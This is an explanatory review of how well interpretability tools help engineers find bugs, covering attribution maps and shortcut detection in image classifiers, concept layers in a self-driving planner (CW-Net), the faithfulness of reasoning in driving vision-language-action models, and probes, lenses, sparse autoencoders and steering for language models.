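A map made from an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag. To find the shortcut, the engineer has to look at an image that contains the tag, and at the map for the class the tag predicts, because each map explains only one class score. If 2% of the test images have a tag and she looks at 30 chosen at random, there is a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that none of them has one. If she already suspects the tag, she can choose images that have it.

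Starting from failures does not always help. A model that relies on the tag can wrongly assign a tagged X-ray of a teenager to "pre-puberty", and the map might then reveal the cause. But the model can also misclassify a younger child's hand because the tag is missing, and then there is nothing to highlight. The braking car is an easier case because the streak is in the image. If a detector relied partly on zebra crossings to recognise pedestrians, it might miss someone crossing elsewhere, and a map of that image could not show the missing stripes.

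In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. They applied Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights broad regions of an image, to one of these mistakes. It highlighted the sheep, which might lead an engineer to collect more photographs of unusual sheep.

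### Testing concepts and ranking training images

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also tested two alternatives to maps. The first, concept activation testing (TCAV), measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the engineer chooses. She collects images that contain the concept, such as hospital tags, along with others that don't. She then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the network's activations at some layer. The classifier's weights give a direction v in the space of activations, and the sensitivity of class k to the concept is:

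S = ∇ₕFₖ · v

Here h stands for the activations and Fₖ for the class score. A positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards "tag" would raise the score. The researchers repeated the training 100 times for each concept to rule out chance results.

The method detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the tests included those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. It did not detect reliance on the blur even when the tests included blur. Tests of ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, gave no sign of a problem in a model that relied on a tag.

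They also looked at ACE, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, so the engineer might not have to think of the tag. But the segmentation separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The second alternative ranks the training images by their estimated influence on a prediction. For a test image t and a training image i, the influence is:

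I(t,i) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on an image. The gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The result estimates how the loss on the test image would change if the training image counted slightly more in training. Because this requires a lot of computation and is unreliable for deep networks, the researchers calculated it on a simpler model trained to imitate the original.

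For a tagged X-ray, the shortcut model's most influential training images included more tagged ones than the normal model's did. An engineer could notice this only if she had chosen a tagged X-ray. More of the shortcut model's top-ranked images also came from the correct class, which could make the defective model look more trustworthy than the normal one.

### Whether people noticed

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions, and said whether they would recommend the model for deployment on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

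| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without the warning, every explanation method lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop in each case. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so people had become unsure about the model without rejecting it. The influential training images lowered the rating of the normal model just as much, so they did not help people tell the two models apart.

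The only median rating low enough to count as a rejection was a 2, given to the shortcut model by people who had both the concept scores and the warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only concept activation helped, and only for visible shortcuts that people knew about in advance. The medians, though, suggest that the warning made people who saw concept scores more suspicious of both models without making them better at finding the defective one. With concept scores, the shortcut model's median was one point below the normal model's whether or not people had the warning, and the same was true with SmoothGrad. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a real improvement.

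### Other kinds of bug

Shortcuts are in some ways a favourable case for attribution maps, because a map can at least highlight a place in the image. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), tried up to 15 methods on four kinds of bug.

For the first, the researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The maps had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 with a target that placed all the importance on the background. But the researchers weighted this target by each method's own map of the empty background, which made high scores easier to get. Without the weighting, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

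The maps were too similar to give an engineer much chance of spotting mislabelled images. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared maps of the same image from two networks, one that had learned the correct label and one that had learned the wrong label. The similarity between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99.

They also simulated a software bug that resets a network's weights, starting with the layers nearest the output. Maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods barely changed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data. Such maps may look convincing because they outline the objects in the picture.

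In the test of the last bug, networks received images of a kind they had not been trained on. Pictures of clothing produced similar-looking gradient maps in a network trained on clothing and in one trained on handwritten digits (similarity 0.70), but the two networks' rankings of the pixels by importance were almost uncorrelated (0.001). People cannot see this difference by looking at the maps.

The 2020 study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They firmly rejected the networks with wrong labels or reset weights, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. Opinions of the network that relied on backgrounds varied more. Most testers said that its maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions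 because they could recognise the breeds themselves. Testers of a medical model might not be able to tell whether its predictions are right.

### A study in which people found the bugs

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) got much better results in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with a network that recognises ten species of bird. In the scenario, an intern had built the network, and the participants had to decide whether it was ready to deploy and what to improve.

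The researchers had planted several bugs in the data. For example, a cactus appeared in every training image of a Gila woodpecker and in no others, so the network used cacti to identify the species. The training images of pine grosbeaks showed mostly red males, so the network often mistook yellow females for goldfinches.

Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. On average they found 3.5 bugs along with ways to correct them, and the most successful found seven. Several proposed splitting the grosbeaks into two classes, one for each sex.

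Crowdworkers had labelled the features highlighted in the interface's SmoothGrad maps, so participants could see how often the network seemed to use a cactus to identify each species. Participants could also search for any feature, compare correct and incorrect predictions side by side, and read an expert's notes on which features should matter.

| | 200-person study | 18-practitioner study |
|---|---|---|
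| Participants | About half had trained a model | All had experience with machine learning |
| Task | Rate whether to deploy a model | Find bugs and suggest corrections |
| Explanations | One type, or predictions only | Several types together |
| Help | Warning for one group | Expert notes, and prompts about particular failures |
| No-explanation baseline | Yes | No |

These differences explain much of the gap. Practitioners with an hour to look for bugs will find more than people who only rate a model. Many of the bugs also caused visible errors, which participants could find by checking which species the network often confused. Most importantly, there was no comparison group. The expert notes and the table of errors might have been enough for some participants to find the bugs without maps.

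The two studies agree more closely on shortcuts that do not visibly hurt performance. The network identified hooded mergansers by the water around them, and it was usually right because the test images also showed water. Participants looked for such problems only when the researchers prompted them or when they came across one while investigating something else. One participant decided from a few images that the network was biased towards colour in general, took further images as confirmation, and stopped looking for other bugs.

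Some of the participants' mistakes came from the explanations. Participants tended to assume that whatever the map highlighted in a correctly classified image was a good feature. Only two of the 18 asked how the maps were computed.

### Highlighting what stands out

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason for the false alarms in *Feature salience*. One of the best-known successes of attribution maps is a 2019 study in which a network that distinguished horses from cars appeared to rely on a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

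In one experiment, networks were trained to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful shortcut. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so it was useless. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version used the shortcut. The chance that they scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat was 92% on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 79% on images where the watermark was useless.

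All five methods, including integrated gradients, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version the network was trained on. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%. The area's importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks. Many of the maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all.

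The researchers then reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures themselves were unchanged, and the networks performed about as well as before. Yet three of the five methods now tended to assign less importance to the watermark than to the same area without one. Integrated gradients was one of the three, which makes sense because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

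The networks in this experiment relied only partly on the watermark, and a stronger shortcut might have changed the maps more. The difference between useful and useless watermarks was consistently in the right direction, but it was far too small to see in a single map. The experiment still supports the 2022 finding of false alarms with a cleaner design, and it weakens the older reports of success. An engineer can make a similar check by running an edge filter on her own images and distrusting any highlight that the filter reproduces.

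### Testing whether a map is faithful

A common test of faithfulness deletes the parts of an input that a map ranks as most important and measures how far the model's score falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a serious flaw in this test. In one example, a network judged whether a piece of code was vulnerable to attack. Deleting the 20% of words ranked highest by either gradients or integrated gradients cut its score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% cut it by 88%.

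The likely reason is that deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the damage itself changes the network's output. In one set of small photographs, an automatic detector flagged 10% of the original images as unlike the training data, but 64% of the images with parts deleted.

He and colleagues therefore change the model gradually and leave the images intact. They train a network to respond to a trigger, such as a small white square, and save copies of the network during training. As the network learns the trigger, a faithful map should highlight the square more. They then measure the correlation between the network's response to the trigger and the share of the square that the map marks as important. In one example, the correlation was 0.98 for plain gradients and 0.61 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the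 image.

A second test keeps the trained network fixed and gradually reveals the square. In one example, integrated gradients scored 0.95 on this test and plain gradients scored −0.88, so a method can do well on one test and badly on another. Integrated gradients was among the best methods for images when scores were averaged over three such tests. He and colleagues also report that engineers can detect shortcuts better with methods that do well on these tests.

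This result does not necessarily contradict the watermark experiment, which found that integrated gradients barely reflected what a network had learned. A correlation measures whether two quantities rise together, not by how much. If the highlighted share of the square rises from 40% to 45% exactly in step with the network's response, the correlation is perfect, but the change is too small for an engineer to notice. The second test has another weakness, because a larger white square also stands out more, whatever the network has learned.

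### Newer maps

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses part of the problem with Segment Attribution Tables, which divide each image into meaningful regions and list the average importance of each region. An engineer can then look for patterns across many images. In tests, the tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. This makes her less likely to overlook a rare tag, but if the underlying maps are biased towards whatever stands out, the table will have the same bias.

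*Learn to Rank* (2026) reports an encouraging demonstration in which researchers put a white circle in every training image of sunglasses and briefly trained a network on them. Their tool had learned to explain the original network, and its first map highlighted ordinary features of the image. The highlight moved to the circle as the tool adjusted the map to the new network in up to five steps. The circle was just as bright when the tool made the first map, so brightness alone does not explain the shift. However, an engineer could already see the circle in the image.

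Bacha and George's method can work when the shortcut is missing from the failed image, because it makes maps of the training images instead. It first looks for training images that would change the network in a similar way to the failed image. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between their gradients with respect to the network's weights:

S = cos(∇ℓ(test), ∇ℓ(training))

It then calculates how much each pixel of the training image affects S. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed other sheep, and the maps highlighted the red square in the corner. The engineer did not need to suspect the square beforehand.

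A red square also stands out, so the objection to ordinary maps could apply here. Bacha and George partly answer it by varying how many of the training images had the square. The more the network relied on the square, the more importance the method assigned to it. They did not test whether engineers would draw the right conclusion from these maps. An engineer who suspected the square could check by adding it to photographs of cows and counting how many the network then classifies as sheep. This is the spurious score from the 2022 study, and it requires no map or access to the network's internals.

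## Readable concepts inside a driving planner

A model with a concept layer bases its final decision on scores for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". These scores can show whether the model treated a bright patch on a wet road as a person, a vehicle or glare. An attribution map can highlight the patch without showing which of these the model took it for.

Researchers call a model built around such a layer a concept bottleneck model. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) applied the design to driving. One part of its model scores concepts such as "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity", and another uses only those scores to predict a value such as the distance to keep.

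CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) adds a concept layer to an existing planner. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional described it in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), and *Nature* published a revised version on 2 September 2026. The two versions report different user studies, so it matters which version a figure comes from.

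### How CW-Net changes the planner

The original planner compares a set of candidate trajectories, each a possible path for the next few seconds. An encoder E turns the scene s and each candidate τᵢ into a list of numbers zᵢ. A reward layer R turns each list into a single score, and the car follows the candidate with the highest one. In simplified form:

zᵢ = E(s, τᵢ)

rᵢ = R(zᵢ)

Nobody can read the numbers in zᵢ. CW-Net keeps the encoder but replaces the reward layer with a concept classifier C and a new reward layer R′:

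cᵢ = C(zᵢ)

r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is a list of concept scores between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only three concepts, and R′ adds 2 times the score for "normal speed", then subtracts 5 times the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 8 times the score for "close to cyclist". (All these numbers are invented.)

| Candidate | Normal speed | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Reward |
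|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Brake | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The car brakes. If an engineer sets the "approaching stopped vehicle" score to zero for both candidates, the rewards become 2 and 0, and the car continues. This shows that the score caused the planner to brake, which an attribution map cannot show by itself.

The concept classifier learns from labelled scenes. The *Nature* version used 130 million of them, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The new reward layer learns to choose the same trajectory as the old one, and in the preprint it did so 94% to 95% of the time.

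This was close enough to leave the driving scores almost unchanged. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account of the *Nature* version, reports a difference in driving capability of less than 1%. Most differences in the preprint were also below 1%, though two were slightly larger.

However, a planner that made ten choices a second and matched the original on 95% of them would still differ from it about once every two seconds. Many of these differences may be trivial, such as a choice between two nearly identical paths. They may also be concentrated in unusual scenes, which have little effect on an average but are the ones engineers want to debug.

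Kenny and colleagues also built a parallel variant, which leaves the original reward layer in control and runs the concept classifier beside it. The car drives exactly as before, and the concept scores don't affect its driving. The scores show only what information the classifier can extract from zᵢ, and the reward layer might not use that information.

### How often the concept scores were right

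The preprint reports that the concept classifier had an average accuracy of 54%, precision of 23% and recall of 77%. Precision is the share of the classifier's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real occurrences that it flags. If a concept occurred 100 times, a classifier with these averages would flag it about 335 times, 77 correctly and 258 wrongly.

The accuracy figure is harder to interpret, because most concepts are absent most of the time. If all three figures come from one pool of yes-or-no judgements, the concepts were present in about 16% of them. A classifier that always answered "absent" would then have been right 84% of the time without detecting any concepts.

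If the encoder represents a stopped vehicle that isn't there, the classifier's score can be wrong about the road but still accurately reflect what the planner represents. The precision figure counts this as a mistake, just as it does when the encoder represents the road correctly and the classifier misreads it. Only the classifier's misreading would mislead someone validating the planner about what it represents.

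### Three unexpected stops

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net on a real Motional car with a safety driver and examined three situations in which people could easily misunderstand why the car stopped.

In one test, the car stopped in a pick-up zone, apparently because of the zone, but the concept scores indicated that it had stopped because of parked cars. This test used the parallel variant, so the scores could not have caused the stop. They are good evidence that the encoder represented the parked cars, but weaker evidence that the planner braked for them. To check the explanation, an engineer would need to compare the car's behaviour in the same zone with and without parked cars.

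In another case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the problem. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov attributes the imaginary vehicle to the planner's training data and writes that the explanation helped the researchers resolve the problem.

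Removing the cone was a simple intervention test that ruled out the cone as the only cause of the stop, but it did not show that the imaginary vehicle was the cause. To test that, an engineer could hold the "approaching stopped vehicle" score at zero, as in the invented example, and see whether the planner still stopped the car. She could also check the list of objects that the perception system had passed to the planner. A stopped vehicle on that list would mean that the fault lay upstream of the planner.

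The third case in the preprint is the most worrying because the car seemed to do the right thing. It stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. But the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious after noticing this.

Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not configured to take cyclists as input. The planner kept choosing unsafe trajectories, and a separate backup system overrode them by braking, so an ordinary road test would have recorded a series of successful stops.

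The low cyclist score did not establish this by itself. It could also have come from a poor concept classifier attached to a planner that handled cyclists well. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that a planner cannot register cyclists. If it can't, the score will certainly be low. If it can, the classifier may still miss the cyclist 23% of the time, going by the average recall. After one low score, the probability that the planner can't register cyclists is:

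0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.23) ≈ 0.19

The score makes the worrying explanation almost four times as likely as before, but a poor classifier is still more likely. Further low scores for the same cyclist would add less evidence than the first, because a classifier that misses a cyclist in one frame will often miss the same cyclist in the next. Deleting the cyclist from the planner's recorded input and running the planner again would be more informative. If every trajectory keeps the same score, the planner was not using the cyclist. An engineer could also read the configuration file.

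### What people learned from the explanations

The preprint includes a study that measured how far 120 people agreed with a mistaken belief about the car's behaviour. In the cone situation, such a belief would be that the cone had made the car stop. Lower agreement is useful evidence that explanations can correct a misunderstanding. But a person can give up a wrong explanation without finding the right one, and nobody in the study had to locate or repair a fault in the planner.

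The Rundown describes different studies in the *Nature* version. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 nonexperts, and another analysed 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that the explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, including during surprising events. Speed and steering are a sensible baseline because they give people something to look at without explaining the planner's choice. However, a person, not the planner, was driving the car when the researchers recorded the public-road scenes for the second study.

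The project's website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. This delay is a bigger problem for a driver who may have to brake within a second than for an engineer replaying a log. Engineers might therefore benefit more than these studies suggest, but the studies did not measure whether engineers would find faults faster or repair more of them.

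### How far the explanations are causally faithful

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist test is a counterexample, because the backup system braked and no concept was involved. The claim can only apply to the planner's choices, so an engineer using the display needs to know whether the planner was in control at the time.

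In the main version of CW-Net, the new reward layer computes its scores from the concepts, so a change in the concepts can change the planner's choice. This is an advantage over explanation tools that only examine a finished decision.

But the wrapped planner only imitates the original, so the concept scores describe the planner in the car only if the company drives with the wrapped one. If it drives with the original and uses CW-Net to debug it, the scores describe a different planner that usually makes the same choice, possibly for different reasons. For example, the original reward layer could have responded to a narrow lane, for which there may be no concept, while the new layer reached the same decision through "approaching stopped vehicle".

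An engineer investigating a failure can at least check whether both planners choose the same trajectory in that scene, since an average match of 94% to 95% does not show that they do. If the trajectories differ, the concept scores do not explain the original planner's mistake. If they match, she can remove the suspected cause from the scene and see whether they still match.

### When scores carry more than their names

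Concept leakage is another problem, and it arises even if the company drives with the wrapped planner. A score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" may also contain information about other things, which the new reward layer can use.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to score two concepts, whether a digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, on images that contained neither. A second model then used only those two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. Since every image lacked both concepts, the concepts' true values were useless for this task, and the second model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

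The concept scores differed slightly between images, depending on how close each image was to the model's boundary for a 4 or a 5. The second model could infer something about the digit's shape from these differences, even though the concept model had finished training before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task. Similarly, a driving planner's "close to cyclist" score might be 0.02 on one empty road and 0.05 on another because the roads differ in width. A reward layer could learn to use that difference, although anyone reading the display would ignore it and conclude that there was no cyclist.

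Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to tell whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true. A network given the true values of only two facts could not be sure of the answer when exactly one of them was true. It scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A concept model with units for the same two facts scored 0.999, because training had hidden information about the third fact in the units' outputs.

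Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true value c, predicted score ĉ and final answer y, the leakage about the answer is in essence:

[I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)

I stands for mutual information and H(y) for the initial uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the answer is whether to brake, and H(y) is 1 bit. If knowing whether there is a stopped vehicle removes 0.3 bits, but the model's score for that concept removes 0.5, the leakage is 0.2. The extra information must have come from something other than the presence of a stopped vehicle.

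Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage, at least two of which could affect CW-Net. One is the use of continuous scores for concepts that are either present or absent, since the unused precision leaves room for other information. Another is an incomplete list of concepts. When the researchers removed concepts from their models' training data, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they tested. A planner may respond to thousands of details of a street, so a list of readable concepts is unlikely to cover them all. The new reward layer is also trained to match the old choices using any information the scores carry.

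Leakage makes interventions harder to interpret. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts cover this, so the model may learn to encode it in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade will then also change what the model has encoded about the spread. An engineer who sets "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero could make the same kind of mistake. If the car then continues, the score was a cause of the stop, but the information in it that caused the stop may have had nothing to do with vehicles.

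One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. Parisini and colleagues found essentially no leakage in models that used binary concepts and trained the two parts independently. Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic, because they found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts, meaningless to a person, could together capture a surprising amount about the images. Still, rounding would be a useful test for CW-Net. If the match with the original planner stayed near 94%, the planner's choice could not depend much on the decimals. A fall to 70% would suggest that it did, though some of the loss could come from real differences in how strongly a concept applied.

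*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels keep their overall pattern but no longer describe the images, so a model that relies only on the labelled concepts should lose its ability to predict the answer. The paper's model showed no sign of leakage in its tests. An older design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final layer drew information about the answer from continuous concept scores.

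### Planners that explain themselves in sentences

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a sentence such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before they produce a trajectory. Sentences can describe things that are missing from a fixed list of concepts, and drivers don't have to interpret a row of probabilities. But the part that produces the trajectory also receives information from the cameras, so it can do this without using the sentence. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that producing a trajectory after some reasoning does not show that the reasoning caused the trajectory.

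In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found early evidence that a driving model's plan often doesn't depend on its written reasoning. They trained versions of several driving models with different inputs and outputs removed. Training without written reasoning made little difference to planning scores, but removing text about the car's own motion and its route caused large drops. A version trained on that text alone, with no images or written reasoning, planned at least as well as the full model. An extra round of training that rewarded reasoning did not substantially restore the connection between reasoning and planning.

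Since each version was a separate model, these results do not show whether a given model would have driven differently if it had written something else. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They had each of four models write its reasoning, changed the text (for example, from "Nudge left" to "Nudge right"), and had that model produce a new trajectory for the same scene. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

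The researchers compared the average shift in the trajectory with the shift when they blanked the cameras. Separately, they checked which side the trajectory ended on when the unedited reasoning mentioned going left or right.

| Model and test scenes | Effect of rewriting the decision (% of camera blanking) | Effect of deleting the text (% of camera blanking) | Trajectory ended on the stated side |
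|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| ORION, DriveLM | −1% | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

AutoVLA's stated direction nearly always matched its trajectory, but rewriting the stated decision changed the trajectory much less than deleting the text. The text and the trajectory may agree because both follow from the driving instructions that AutoVLA receives. Their agreement could therefore lead an engineer who checked nothing else to conclude wrongly that the text controlled the car.

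Alpamayo-1.5 shows almost the reverse. Changing the decision in its text moved the end of the trajectory an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, so the content of the text affected the trajectory. But the model's own statements about left and right were no better than chance at predicting which side the car would end up on.

Both results can be true, because many of the rewrites changed the car's speed, which can move the end of a trajectory a long way without moving it sideways. The direction test may also be too strict for Alpamayo, whose sentences often describe a small nudge around an obstacle, such as a stopped truck. A car that nudges right may return to its lane before the trajectory ends, or end up on the left because the road bends that way. The side where the car finishes is a better test of a turn at a junction than of a nudge.

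Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove objects that the models' explanations had given as reasons, such as a truck or a construction barricade. For the three models they tested this way, AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, the new explanations no longer included the removed objects, but the trajectory did not always follow the new reasoning. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its trajectory stayed about the same.

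Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. In 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo's reasoning before and after a round of training that improved its trajectories. The trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The evidence is limited because it depends on an annotator's judgement of which explanations fitted the scene.

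They then tried to train for faithfulness. In their ideal planner, the scene determines a description, the description determines a justification, the justification determines a decision, and the decision determines the trajectory, and no step can be bypassed. A planner that writes sentences has to learn the last of these dependencies, whereas CW-Net's concept layer imposes it by design, although other information can still leak through.

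Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to check the four links in this chain and a fifth between the justification and the trajectory. An explanation passes only if all five are consistent, so if each link held independently 95% of the time, only 77% of explanations would pass. Using the critic's scores as a reward improved faithfulness by 4% over a model trained to match its actions to its reasoning, and by 18% over one trained only to reduce trajectory error. This training also made the planner 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing model when the researchers changed something unusual in the scene.

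The critic can reject a sentence that contradicts the car's path, but it cannot show that the sentence produced the path. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write an explanation that perfectly matches its trajectory while computing that trajectory in another way. To detect this, an engineer would still have to change the decision in the text from "keep lane" to "turn right" and check whether the planned path turns.

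## Reading a language model's internal activations

A model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer, but an engineer with white-box access can examine the numbers the model computed along the way. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer uses these lists to calculate changes, which it adds to the numbers already there. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

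Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers and produces a list of 8,192 numbers for each token at each layer, so a 100-token prompt produces about 65 million numbers. We call one such list h. Nobody can read h directly, so researchers have built tools to interpret it.

Suppose an assistant sometimes answers English prompts in Russian, and an engineer suspects that it takes these users for Russian speakers.

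### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, like the ones Zheng and colleagues used to look for the failing step in an agent's transcript. The engineer could collect 500 English prompts by Russian speakers and 500 by other people, run the model on them and record h at one layer. Training then finds weights w and a constant b for which

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

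is close to 1 for the Russian speakers and close to 0 for the others. For a new prompt, she sees a single probability. If p is high mainly for prompts that got Russian answers, her suspicion becomes more likely.

The probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the label. If the Russian speakers in her sample mostly asked about programming, the probe may be detecting programming. *Beyond Decodability* (Chrupała, 2026) raises this problem and adds that ordinary probes can't directly compare how much different features contribute to the activations. Chrupała reverses the method and predicts the activations from known features, such as syntax and vocabulary.

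Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information. For example, h might have only two numbers, with the second equal to 1 for Russian speakers and 0 for everyone else. If the later layers use only the first number, a probe that reads the second will always be right, but changing the second number will never change the answer. Real models probably contain a lot of information like this, because they learn to predict all kinds of text, and a fact that helps predict one word may be irrelevant to the next decision.

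### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labelled examples. A language model normally multiplies h at the last layer by a matrix U to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix to h from an earlier layer:

logits = U h

(Many models also rescale h first.) The engineer sees a ranked list of tokens for each layer and position. If "Russian" ranks high at layer 50 when the prompt doesn't mention Russia, she has a clue to investigate.

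The lens can express an activation only as single tokens, and it works poorly where a layer stores information in a format that U doesn't fit. A token that ranks high at layer 50 may also have no effect on the answer, because later layers can leave it unused or overwrite it.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer design, the Jacobian lens. It translates h with a matrix based on how small changes in an activation affect later computation, averaged over many positions in many texts. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so their improved version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In tests they present as preliminary, the improved version was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. However, because the matrix is an average, it may not be accurate for the prompt that the engineer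 is debugging.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the engineer has to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from the activations themselves. One half of this small network turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths fᵢ, nearly all of them zero. The other half rebuilds h by adding up the directions dᵢ that belong to the active features:

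ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises strong activity, which pushes most features to zero.

The engineer sees which features were active on each token. Each feature usually has a label that a person or a language model wrote after reading the texts that activate it most. OpenAI, for example, reports a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o.

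These labels are guesses, so a feature labelled "Russian speaker" might actually respond to missing articles in English sentences. As with a probe, a feature can also be active without affecting the answer, because the autoencoder's training rewards rebuilding the parts of h that the model ignores as much as the parts it uses. *Methodological disaster zone* discusses the complaint that training these networks is more art than science, and notes that the networks did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models.

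### Steering

Steering changes an activation, so it can test whether the model uses what the other tools find. The engineer runs the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as the same question from a Russian speaker and from an English speaker. She subtracts the average activation for one set from the average for the other to get a direction v. She then runs the model on a new prompt and, at one layer, replaces

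h → h + αv

where α sets the strength. She sees the normal answer next to the steered one. If a negative α stops the Russian answers, the model was probably using something that lies along v.

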